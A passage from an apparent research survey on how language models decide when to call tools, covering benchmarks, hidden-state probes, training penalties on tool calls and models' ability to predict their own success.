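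Telling a model to write code doesn't always help. In Game 24, the player combines given numbers into an expression equal to 24, such as 12 × (6 − 4) × 1 for the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 12. GPT-4o succeeded 5 percent of the time when it had to answer with a single program, compared with 23 percent when it used only words. Its programs often just tested a guess instead of searching through the possible expressions. When it could run code and revise its answer, telling it to use code raised its success rate from 18 to 63 percent. Across 14 tasks and six models, Chen and colleagues found no single best way to steer models between code and words.

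### A test with easy and hard versions of each task

Code could solve all of those tasks, so they reveal more about missed calls than needless ones. Sun and colleagues designed their benchmark, When2Tool, to measure both. It has 18 environments, each with one type of task and its own simulated tools. Fifteen have self-contained tasks that mostly need one call at most, and three have tasks with three steps, each of which uses the result of the one before. The environments cover three reasons for needing a tool:

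| What the model has to judge | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Can it compute the answer? | Count the ways to choose 2 items from 5 | Count the ways to choose 25 items from 50 |
| Does it know the answer? | Give the year of the first Moon landing | Give the year of the Accord of Velmorath, an invented treaty |
| Can it carry out every step reliably? | Say whether two meetings overlap | Find the first free hour among 15 meetings |

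Medium tasks, such as giving the year of the Treaty of Tordesillas, fall between these. To check the levels, Sun and colleagues tested six open-weight Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on the tasks without tools. On average, the models got 69 percent of the easy tasks right, 54 percent of the medium ones and 16 percent of the hard ones.

The models called tools freely when they had no instructions about when to use them. On the 750 easy single-step tasks, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls and Qwen3-1.7B made 864. Sun and colleagues describe this as overuse, which fits Llama-3.3-70B because it can do about three quarters of the easy tasks without tools. The description fits Qwen3-1.7B less well, since that model gets only 37 percent of them right without tools and so probably needed many of its calls.

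Llama-3.3-70B may call tools too rarely on the three-step tasks. It made 985 calls on 450 of them, about two per task, and got 62 percent right. When the prompt required tool use, it made 1,243 calls and got 78 percent right.

### Prompts that discourage tool use

The obvious remedy for overuse is to ask for fewer calls. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" had almost no effect. Qwen3-32B, for example, made 2,404 calls on the 2,250 single-step tasks by default and 2,394 with that instruction. Telling the models that tools were expensive and that they should use them sparingly had a larger effect, but it also removed calls that they needed. These are the averages for the six models, compared with no instruction:

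| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls saved per 100 tasks | 55 | 47 | 35 |
| Right answers lost per 100 tasks | 6.3 | 7.9 | 11.1 |
| Right answers lost per 100 calls saved | 11.3 | 16.9 | 31.5 |

The last row, which Sun and colleagues call the accuracy cost per saved call, is nearly three times as high for hard tasks as for easy ones. Some of that difference is unavoidable, since dropping a call lowers accuracy more when the model can't do the task without it. The first row is better evidence of how well the models chose which calls to drop. A model that chose well would have dropped hardly any calls on hard tasks, but these models dropped 35 per 100 tasks. They dropped more on easy tasks, so they were not choosing at random.

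The two Llama models are partial exceptions to this pattern. Asking Llama-3.3-70B to use tools sparingly slightly raised its accuracy on easy and medium tasks and barely changed it on hard ones, which suggests that some of its tool calls had been lowering its accuracy.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. When the researchers added this step to their request to use tools sparingly, Qwen3-14B lost 6.6 right answers per 100 calls avoided on easy tasks, down from 14.9, but it still lost 34.7 on hard tasks. The Llama models could not handle the extra step. Llama-3.3-70B would write that it was going to call a tool and then never produce a valid call, and its accuracy fell from 83 to 48 percent.

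### Comparing calls with each model's own needs

Difficulty levels are only a rough guide to whether a particular model needs a tool. Cheng and colleagues used the stricter standard described earlier, which counts a tool as necessary if the model fails at least one of ten attempts without it. They gave four small models a calculator for the 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests factual reliability, and recorded whether each model called the tool.

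These are the counts for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic:

| | Called the calculator | Did not call it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed it | 438 | 140 | 578 |
| Did not need it | 1,526 | 1,896 | 3,422 |
| Total | 1,964 | 2,036 | 4,000 |

Qwen3-8B made the wrong choice on 140 + 1,526 = 1,666 problems, a mismatch rate of 41.7 percent. But this rate can be misleading when most problems don't need a tool. If the model had never called the calculator, it would have been wrong only on the 578 problems where it needed one. Its mismatch rate would have been lower, at 14.5 percent, even though it made no decisions about when to use the tool.

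The Matthews correlation coefficient avoids this problem by measuring whether calls and needs go together. It is 1 if the model calls the tool exactly when it needs it, 0 if its calls have no relation to its needs, and −1 if it calls the tool exactly when it doesn't need it. The numerator multiplies the two counts of right choices and subtracts the product of the two counts of wrong ones. The denominator is the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

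MCC = (438 × 1,896 − 1,526 × 140) / √(578 × 3,422 × 1,964 × 2,036) ≈ 0.22

Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 76 percent of the problems where it needed it and on 45 percent of those where it didn't, which is a weak positive relation between need and use.

The next table gives the four models' errors as percentages of all questions, along with correlations calculated from Cheng and colleagues' counts.

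| | Skipped a needed call | Made a needless call | Mismatch | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 38.2 | 41.7 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5 | 12.0 | 26.5 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1 | 8.4 | 38.5 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0 | 15.0 | 54.0 | −0.07 |
| **TruthfulQA** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.9 | 13.2 | 31.1 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.7 | 23.1 | 41.8 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 14.9 | 30.8 | 0.23 |
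| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.1 | 12.7 | 32.8 | 0.10 |

None of the correlations is above 0.23. On arithmetic, Llama-3.2-3B was slightly more likely to call the calculator when it didn't need it than when it did. Qwen3-4B has the lowest mismatch rate on arithmetic, largely because it needed few calls and made few. Qwen3-8B has a much higher mismatch rate, but its calls correlated a little more strongly with its needs.

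Whether a model more often makes needless tool calls or skips needed ones depends on both the model and the task. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B's errors were mostly needless calls, while the other three models mostly skipped needed ones. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B skipped more needed calls than it made needless ones, and Qwen3-4B did the opposite. A general instruction to use tools more, or less, would therefore help a model on one set of questions and hurt it on the other.

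### How the threshold affects the result

The finding that Qwen3-8B overuses the calculator does not depend on the exact standard for needing it, which is at least one failure in ten attempts. If the standard required more failures, some of the 578 problems in the top row of the Qwen3-8B table would move to the row below, and the number of needless calls could only rise above 1,526. With 15 attempts instead of 10, the share of problems on which Qwen3-8B needs the calculator rises from 14.4 to 16.3 percent, or by about 75 problems. Even if it had called the calculator on every one of those, more than 1,400 needless calls would remain.

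The finding that Llama-3.2-3B underuses the calculator is less secure. The count of 1,559 skipped calls includes every problem that the model failed once in ten attempts and then tried without help. Skipping the calculator is only a small risk if the model usually gets such a problem right. A looser standard would exclude some of these problems, and how many depends on how often the model fails each one.

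Neither the mismatch rate nor the correlation measures how much harm the errors do. A calculator call takes almost no time or money, so Qwen3-8B's 1,526 needless calls may do less harm than the 140 needed calls it skipped. With a slow or expensive tool, the needless calls could do more harm.

### Newer models

Both studies used small or older open-weight models. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested a wider range of models, including Grok-4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool because the tool returns a value that differs from what the model would probably remember. The other 250 are control tasks that the model should answer without one.

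Seventeen of the 19 models usually erred by calling tools too rarely. They called a tool on fewer than 2 percent of the control tasks but failed to make a valid call on 12 to 29 percent of the tasks that needed one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no needless calls and missed 16 percent of the needed ones, while GPT-5.4 Mini made no needless calls and missed 14 percent. The prompt told the models when to call a tool and when to answer directly, which probably made the decision easier than in ordinary use. Soni also gave each task the same label for every model.

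Of the other two models, Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on 78 percent of the control tasks and Llama-3.1-8B on 98 percent. In Cheng and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B called the calculator on only 19 percent of the arithmetic problems. The 8B model has no fixed tendency to use tools too much or too little, and a result from one set of tasks and prompts may not carry over to another.

*Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models, including the strongest from late 2026, on 191 longer tasks, such as checking expense claims against photographs of receipts. For each task, people mapped the facts and intermediate results that could lead to the answer. A tool call counts as effective if it is the first to supply one of these or if it enables a later call that does. The averages cover only the tasks that a model completed successfully.

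On 148 routine tasks, where the model follows a given procedure, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 93 percent of the time, and 82 percent of its tool calls were effective. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 88 percent, with 76 percent of its calls effective, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded on 81 percent, but with only 37 percent of its calls effective. On the 43 tasks where the model had to work out a strategy, the share of effective calls fell to 52 percent for Astra, 46 percent for Opus and 22 percent for DeepSeek.

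Models can get the same answer with very different amounts of work. In an audit of 32 receipts, GPT-6.1 Sol combined the images into four sheets and finished in 14 calls. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 85 calls to reach the same correct result.

Some calls that this test counts as ineffective are still useful. Confirming a known fact with a second tool earns no credit, even where a careful auditor would do it. All the tasks require tools, so they test how efficiently a model gathers evidence, not whether it can tell that it needs any.

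### Influences other than need

Irrelevant details can change whether a model checks something. In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) gave a DeepSeek model a simulated task with five doors, seven keys and a register of which door each key belonged to and whether it worked. Each session covered only the first door. The model could inspect a key before using it, but was told that this would only repeat the information in the register. It inspected the key in 14 of 48 sessions. In another 48 sessions, the conversation began with the user writing "Penguins are birds." and the assistant acknowledging it, and the model never inspected the key. It opened the door in every session under both conditions.

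The order in which the tools were listed also affected whether the model inspected a key first. In a version with one door and two working keys, it did so in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was at the top of the list, and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool was. These results come from one model with its reasoning mode off, and in several other versions of the task it never inspected a key.

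A tool can even affect a model that doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions each, and the models got 98.2 percent right. When the researchers then offered a tool on a related subject that could not help, such as a weather lookup for a question about which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather, the models got 63.5 percent right.

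Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 23.4 percent when it had access to a weather tool, although it called the tool in only 7.8 percent of cases. Without the tool, it could identify an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, but with the tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. The model would have done well on a test that scored only its decisions about when to call the tool. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope to its instructions raised its accuracy to 64.4 percent. Grok 4.1 Fast made more needless calls, in 16 percent of cases, but still answered every question correctly.

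Agents can also keep calling a tool after judging its results worthless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search source that had stopped returning anything useful. The agents called its results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time, but most rarely stopped searching as a result. Every model's success rate improved when the surrounding software made it answer after five useless results in a row.

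Training may explain part of the overuse, because a reward given only for a correct final answer does not discourage unnecessary calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports that balancing this reward with others during training cut unnecessary calls by 66.7 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7 percent in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy. In *CoBRA*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen3-4B on the difference between its reward with the tool and its reward without it. This signal is closer to the value-of-information rule than a label based only on failure, and training on it made the model search less and answer questions near the boundary more accurately.

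A second cause, according to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, is that models misjudge what they know. Training aimed at this fault reduced tool use by 82.8 percent and improved accuracy. Overuse would then be partly a failure to monitor their own knowledge. However, Cheng and colleagues conclude from the internal activations of two of their models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, that most of the errors arise later, between recognizing the need for a tool and acting on it.

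## When a model skips a tool it needs, did it know it needed one?

In the arithmetic test, Llama-3.1-8B needed the calculator on 1,623 problems and skipped it on 1,204 of them. Researchers have studied the internal workings of such models to find out whether they fail to recognize that they need the tool, or recognize it but don't act on it.

### Reading the need for a tool from hidden states

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which every layer updates. The hidden state of the prompt's last token matters most here, because the model uses it to generate the first word of its reply.

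A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a hidden state. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights that best fit examples with known answers, without changing the language model.

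Sun and colleagues trained a probe for each of six models on 900 tasks, labeling a tool necessary if the model had failed the task without one. The probe used the hidden states from every layer after the model had read the task but before it had written anything. On 2,250 new tasks, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.89 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B, where guessing would give 0.5. With only 90 training examples, the AUROC was still above 0.81 for every model.

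### Recognizing the need and acting on it

Cheng and colleagues trained two probes, one to predict whether the model needed the tool and one to predict whether it would call it. If the model needed a calculator but the first probe predicted no need, they counted it as a failure to recognize the need. If the first probe correctly predicted the need but the model still answered directly, they counted it as a failure to act on it.

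In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, failures to act were by far the larger group on both arithmetic and factual questions. Many occurred where the probe's probability was close to 0 or 1, so they were not confined to borderline cases.

Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, so the angle between the two directions shows how similar the probes are. Cosine similarity is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the Qwen models, the directions for needing and calling the calculator partly lined up in the middle layers. They were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last token, where the start of the reply is determined. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the two directions were also nearly perpendicular at the final layer, with a similarity of −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions.

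This is weaker evidence than it may seem of a disconnect between recognizing the need for a tool and calling one. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The models' calls also correlated only weakly with their needs (at most 0.23), so we would hardly expect probes that predict the two to point the same way.

A more informative test is to change the hidden states and see what the model does. Pushing them along the calling direction corrected at least 94 percent of the wrong decisions on arithmetic and 66 to 99 percent on factual questions, so that direction influences behavior. Cheng and colleagues did not run this test on the need direction, and they describe their evidence for it as correlational.

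The signal of need was also weaker for factual questions. In Llama-3.1-70B, the need probe reached a Matthews correlation of 0.4 for arithmetic at 86 percent of the positions tested, but for factual questions at only 40 percent. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because harder sums are visibly longer, while the wording of a factual question gives little clue to its difficulty.

Asking the models whether they needed a tool worked badly. On arithmetic, their yes-or-no answers had a correlation of 0.07 to 0.23 with their actual needs, about as poor as their tool calls. On the factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" all 817 times. Asking also changed the models' decisions about calling the tool on 18 to 49 percent of questions, so the yes-or-no answers are a poor guide to how a model behaves when nobody asks.

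Wu and colleagues found a similar difference between hidden states and self-reports. They trained a small neural network on the final hidden state of each of six open models. For most of the models, the network predicted the need for help more accurately than the model's own statements did. The improvement was largest for the smaller models.

### Does a readable signal mean that the model knows?

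A classifier trained on a model's hidden states can predict when the model will fail. Sun and colleagues conclude from these probes that models already know when they need tools. The probes don't establish this, because the hidden states may contain information that a classifier can extract but the model doesn't use.

The probe might also be detecting surface features of the task rather than self-knowledge. Hard tasks in the benchmark contain longer numbers, longer programs and invented names, and models usually fail them. A probe that detected only these features would therefore get a high AUROC.

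The probes detected more than the difficulty level, which rules out the simplest version of the objection. A probe that detected only the level would do no better than chance among tasks of the same level, but the AUROC was 0.86 to 0.96 among easy tasks, 0.83 to 0.91 among medium ones and 0.88 to 0.96 among hard ones. However, each level mixes 15 types of task, and the easy tasks are not all equally easy. One asks for the capital of France, and another for the MD5 hash of "hello", which takes a long calculation unless the model has memorized it. A probe that recognized the type of task could therefore still do well within a level.

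Transfer tests partly address this. Sun and colleagues trained probes on three of the five task types in each category, then used them to guide tool calls on all five. The results were close to those of the original probes, though the test included the three types used in training. In a harder test, they applied the Qwen3-4B probe, trained on the benchmark, to six collections of ordinary factual questions without retraining it. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80, compared with 0.95 on the benchmark. Some of the signal carries over to questions where the length of a number is no help, but much of it is lost.

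Sun and colleagues also trained another probe just to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At about 0.46 tool calls per task, Qwen3-4B got 84.8 percent of tasks right when guided by the original probe and 82.2 percent when guided by the difficulty probe. The difficulty probe had fewer training examples, which may explain some of the gap. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the signal is independent of surface cues.

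Relying on surface cues doesn't necessarily rule out self-knowledge, though. People reach for a calculator when they see long numbers because they know they are bad at long multiplication. To count as self-knowledge, the signal has to reflect the limits of the particular model. Researchers could test this with problems that one model can solve and another can't, by checking whether the first model's hidden states predict the second model's failures as well as they predict the first model's own. If they did, the probe would be measuring the problem rather than the model's grasp of its own abilities.

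When a model skips a tool it needs, its hidden states often contain a usable signal that it needs the tool, at least on arithmetic and similar tasks. But none of these studies showed that the model itself uses this signal as a judgment about its abilities, so the evidence doesn't establish that the model knew.

### Using the probe to make the decision

The warning can be useful whether or not it counts as knowledge. Cheng and colleagues forced a tool call whenever the need probe predicted a need and blocked it otherwise. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the decision about whether to call the tool did not match the model's need for it. The last column gives this percentage for a model that never calls the tool, calculated from their counts for the full question sets.

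| | Model decides | Probe decides | Never call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30.5 | 19.9 | 26.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8 | 14.8 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 28.7 | 15.9 | 27.9 |

The probe beats both alternatives in every row. But for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, most of the improvement comes from preventing needless calls, which a rule against using the calculator would also prevent.

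Sun and colleagues use a gentler method called PROBE&PREFILL. The probe estimates the probability that the model needs a tool. If the probability is below a threshold, the software starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise the reply starts with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from that sentence but can still do the opposite. The probe takes less than a millisecond, and raising the threshold makes tool use less frequent.

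With a threshold of 0.5, the six models made 38 percent fewer tool calls on average, and their accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points. The method was also much more selective than asking the models to use tools sparingly. On hard tasks, it eliminated 24 calls per 100 tasks and lost about one right answer, while asking the models to use fewer tools eliminated 35 calls and lost 11 right answers.

The models varied widely around this average. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points and Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. The larger model's gain probably has little to do with the probe. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 should have switched many tasks from one opening sentence to the other, but the model's accuracy stayed between 88 and 89 percent and its tool calls barely changed. It seems to have benefited from having an opening sentence, regardless of which one. When the software instead forced it to follow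 the probe, by starting either a tool call or a final answer for it, its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only 56 percent, possibly because starting with the final answer left it no room to reason first.

The method can also add tool calls that a model would have skipped. Llama-3.3-70B had called tools too rarely on the three-step tasks. At the best threshold, the method raised its calls from 985 to 1,789 and its accuracy from 62 to 80 percent.

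In another comparison, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve the task without tools, then used the probability it gave to "no" to choose the opening sentence. At about 0.76 tool calls per task, the model got 87.1 percent right with this method and 90.4 percent with the probe. Asking the model recovered much of the useful information here, probably because a probability contains more detail than a yes or no.

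A correct prediction of need does not guarantee that the tool will help. When Wu and colleagues let their need estimator decide when to use a tool, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B went from never searching to searching for 73 percent of the entities it had to describe, and its score rose from 0.70 to 0.79. On word problems with large numbers, the estimator raised the model's calculator use from 5 to 43 percent, but the model's score fell from 0.51 to 0.43. Similar estimators of whether a tool would be useful were unreliable. A hidden state recorded before the call can reflect the model's own abilities, but it contains no information about what the tool will return.

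### Using stated confidence to decide on retries

Cao and colleagues built a controller that decides whether a model should try a problem again, without access to hidden states. This is a choice about more reasoning rather than an empirical check, but it depends on the same link between monitoring and control. Nine models rated their chance of success before and after attempting each problem. The ratings predicted success to some extent, but the models did not consistently reason longer when they were less confident.

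The controller, which they call a metacognitive harness, makes that connection from outside. A small classifier, trained on 100 separate problems, uses the two ratings to decide whether to accept the answer or trigger another attempt. The next attempt can use the earlier answers, ratings and stated doubts, but not the earlier working, which might lead to the same mistake. If there are several attempts, a final step picks one without using the ratings, because a model's confidence hardly varies between attempts at the same problem.

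With the harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 48.3 to 56.9 percent correct on 1,859 problems in science, coding and visual reasoning. It averaged 2.4 attempts per problem and cost $0.78 instead of $0.29. Making four attempts at every problem and having a model combine them cost $1.42 and reached only 53.7 percent. Almost all the improvement came on problems where the model was initially unsure. Accuracy rose from 16 to 42 percent among the least confident answers and fell from 67 to 64 percent among the most confident.

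It is less certain whether the confidence ratings caused the improvement. In a smaller test on 100 problems, the harness got 47.0 percent right, and retrying at random with the same number of attempts got 45.7 percent. The 95 percent interval for the harness ran from 37 to 57 percent, so the test was too small to show whether it did better than random retrying. The ratings did identify good answers. When the harness stopped after one attempt, its answer was right 77 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for random stopping. Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the nine models whose ratings passed every check of discrimination and calibration.

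### Training with a price on tool calls

Changing the model itself would remove the need for an outside controller. Sun and colleagues tried this by training Qwen3-4B to imitate 6,000 examples in which it answered directly when it could and used a tool when it couldn't. After training, its tool calls rose slightly, from 0.94 to 1.00 per task.

Most other attempts use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. To discourage needless calls, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, scaled the reward for a correct answer by a factor that falls with the number of calls, m. One version of their method, OTC-PO, uses

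r = cos(mπ / (2m + c))

where c sets how quickly the reward falls. If c is 2, the factor is 1 for no calls, 0.71 for one and 0.5 for two. Another version compares each attempt with the correct attempt that used the fewest calls. Training reduced calls by up to 68.3 percent in small Qwen models with comparable accuracy.

A penalty on tool calls can teach a model to guess, because a lucky guess without a tool gets the highest reward. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that its reimplementation of OTC-PO lowered accuracy, by 14.2 percent in one case. The paper's alternative method takes problem difficulty into account. On a set of competition math problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way made 44.4 percent fewer tool calls and gained 6.6 points in accuracy.

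Other methods try to penalize only unnecessary calls. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a second language model judges whether each call was necessary, and the reward falls if it was not. But its judgment is based on what a competent model could do, so a weaker model may lose reward for calls it needed. *Translate-R1* (2026), which trains a model to use a translation tool, applies the penalty only after the model has answered the same question correctly without the tool in a set number of attempts. This is much closer to measuring the model's own need, and it gives less weight to a single lucky guess.

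Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, set a budget of tool calls for each task before training begins. Another model estimates the budget by reducing a successful solution to its essential steps. An extra call uses a third of a budget of three but a tenth of a budget of ten, so the penalty per call is smaller on tasks that require more calls. Failed attempts still earn some credit for the evidence they found. A low-effort or high-effort tag in the prompt changes the penalty, which lets the user choose how freely the trained model calls tools.

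The next table gives the percentage of 165 GAIA tasks solved, with average calls per task in brackets. GAIA is a benchmark of long tasks that require tools.

| Qwen3.5 model | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5 (8.3) | 28.1 (4.1) | 31.9 (5.0) | 31.9 (7.6) |
| 9B | 40.2 (8.3) | 40.6 (5.0) | 39.8 (3.4) | 43.8 (4.4) |
| 27B | 51.3 (10.7) | 52.1 (5.6) | 57.4 (5.2) | 54.7 (6.1) |

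The OTC-PO result for the largest model comes from partway through training. After 300 steps, that model had almost stopped using tools, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt. Its target was the fewest calls in any of its own correct attempts, so the target kept falling as it made fewer calls. CARE-PO's fixed budgets avoid this, and none of the three models trained with them stopped calling tools.

Fewer calls do not by themselves show better judgment about when a tool is needed. More than half of the 9B model's reduction in calls at low effort came from attempts that had previously reached the 20-call limit, and almost all of those attempts had failed. A judge model rated 58 percent of the removed calls as repeats and 20 percent as adding no information, but it rated 21 percent as necessary, which is about one necessary call lost per question.

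The loss mattered more on simpler questions, where there were fewer wasted calls to remove. On one set of questions that mostly required combining two facts, the 9B model's accuracy fell from 75.8 percent before training to 70.4 percent at high effort and 63.2 percent at low effort. The 4B and 27B models, whose number of calls fell by less, did not lose significant accuracy on this set or three similar ones.

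## How well do models predict whether they will succeed?

The simplest way to test whether a model can predict its own success is to ask it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* did this with 1,140 short programming tasks. Each model estimated its percentage chance of solving a task, then attempted the task in a separate session. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, even though the prompt warned that failing after a confident prediction would have very serious consequences.

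Most of the models were still better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones and seemed to distinguish the two kinds of task better. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

### Putting a price on failure

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts, which it could accept or decline. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and the model learned the result before the next offer. The model could solve half of the tasks on average, so accepting every contract would earn nothing in the long run, while perfect choices would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

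GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of them by the fifth offer, and its profit rose, even though it had not become better at distinguishing contracts it would complete from those it would fail. Declining contracts at random would not have helped, because it would still have failed half of the remaining ones. Its ratings must already have contained useful information, which it began to use once it became more cautious.

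Barkan and colleagues call the models' decisions approximately rational because each model almost always accepted contracts when its stated chance of success was above a certain cutoff and declined them when it was below. The cutoffs were also consistent with preferring more money to less and disliking risk. But the models had to write their estimate before their decision on the same line, which probably made the two more consistent. The result doesn't show that an agent's decisions follow its confidence when nobody asks for an estimate.

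The choice of tasks also limits how well the game can measure self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that either all or none of the models in their original group had solved. A model could do well by recognizing which tasks are hard for models in general, without knowing anything about its own limits.

Progress on a task did not reliably improve the models' estimates. In a third experiment, ten models tried to fix 499 software bugs and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicted their success no better than the other models.

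### Judging a finished repair

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied 100 harder repairs, which required changes to about four files on average. One agent attempted each repair, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that it would succeed. The second agent could read the code but not the test results. In one version it gave its estimate before the repair began, in another it did so after seeing the finished repair, and in a third it was told to look for bugs in the finished repair first.

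| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs that worked | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| **Average estimate** | | | |
| Before the repair | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After seeing the repair | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Before the repair | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| After seeing the repair | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

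Gemini 3 Pro predicted that 77 percent of its finished repairs would work, but 22 percent did. All three models were slightly worse at telling which repairs would work after seeing the finished repair than before writing it, perhaps because plausible-looking code raised their confidence. With only 100 tasks, these before-and-after differences could easily be due to chance.

Looking for bugs lowered the estimates of all three models. One repair, which failed, was supposed to add an identifier to a library catalog's search results. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85 percent chance of being correct because the new line looked right. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25 percent because it found that another function would leave the identifier out of the output.

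Some of the improvement came from general pessimism rather than from finding faults. When most repairs fail, any instruction that makes a model more pessimistic will improve its calibration. That seems to be all that happened with GPT-5.2-Codex, whose estimates fell by an average of 11 points for repairs that worked and 12 for repairs that didn't. Bug hunting reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, but rescaling its original estimates with a formula reduced the error to 0.01. Gemini lowered its estimates by 18 points for failed repairs and 5 for working ones, and Claude lowered its estimates by 16 and 8. This suggests that these two models found some real faults, although neither difference was statistically significant.

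Even the bug-hunting estimates were worse than a constant guess. Their Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Using each model's average success rate as the estimate for every repair would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, respectively.

Kaddour and colleagues also had the second agent give estimates partway through a repair. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate fell from 58 percent when a quarter of the work was done to 17 percent at three quarters. It fell slightly more for repairs that eventually succeeded than for those that failed, so the drop was not a useful sign of failure. Barkan and colleagues instead saw confidence rise in the Claude Sonnet models. In their experiment, the agent doing the work rated itself, which may explain the difference.

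### Tests that score choices

Some researchers score what a model chooses to do, since its stated confidence may have little influence on its behavior. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, which lists metacognition as one of ten faculties that a generally intelligent system needs. The paper defines metacognition to include both monitoring and control, and names it among the areas that lack good benchmarks.

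*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) introduces the Delegate Game, which adapts a method from research on animals, since they cannot report their confidence in words. The model and a simulated teammate first answer 50 questions, and the model sees which ones the teammate got right. The model then answers each new question itself or delegates it to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible for the team. Delegating resembles an empirical check because the model turns to an outside source whose reliability it has observed.

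If the model chooses well which questions to keep and which to pass to its teammate, the team can do better than either player alone. Suppose each player gets half the questions right, and the teammate does equally well on the questions the model can answer and the ones it can't. If the model kept only the questions it could answer, the team would get 75 percent right, with 50 percent from the model and 25 percent from the teammate.

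The main score is a partial correlation between whether the model got a question right in an earlier test and whether it kept that question in the game. The calculation removes the effect of visible features such as topic and length, so a model gets no credit for treating long questions as hard. The highest score among 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3, where 1 is perfect.

This probably understates how well the models could predict their own success, because they changed their answers to nearly 30 percent of the questions they kept. For models whose answer probabilities are available, Ackerman also compared their choices with their uncertainty in the earlier test and found correlations of up to almost 0.5.

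The effect on team results was small. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of the better player, by 5.4 percentage points on a set of science questions and 8.6 on a set of factual ones. In most other cases, the team would have done better if the stronger player had answered everything. Some models delegated questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at them, and OpenAI's models tended to delegate too few questions.

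Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 72 questions and let them answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. A direct answer earned full credit if right and nothing if wrong. Answering with a hint earned half credit, and declining earned a quarter.

Let p be the model's chance of being right unaided and q its chance with a hint. The expected credit is p for answering directly, q/2 for taking a hint and 1/4 for declining. If hints always revealed the answer, the model should take one whenever p is below 50 percent. If hints raised the model's chance of being right only to 60 percent, it should take one whenever p is below 30 percent.

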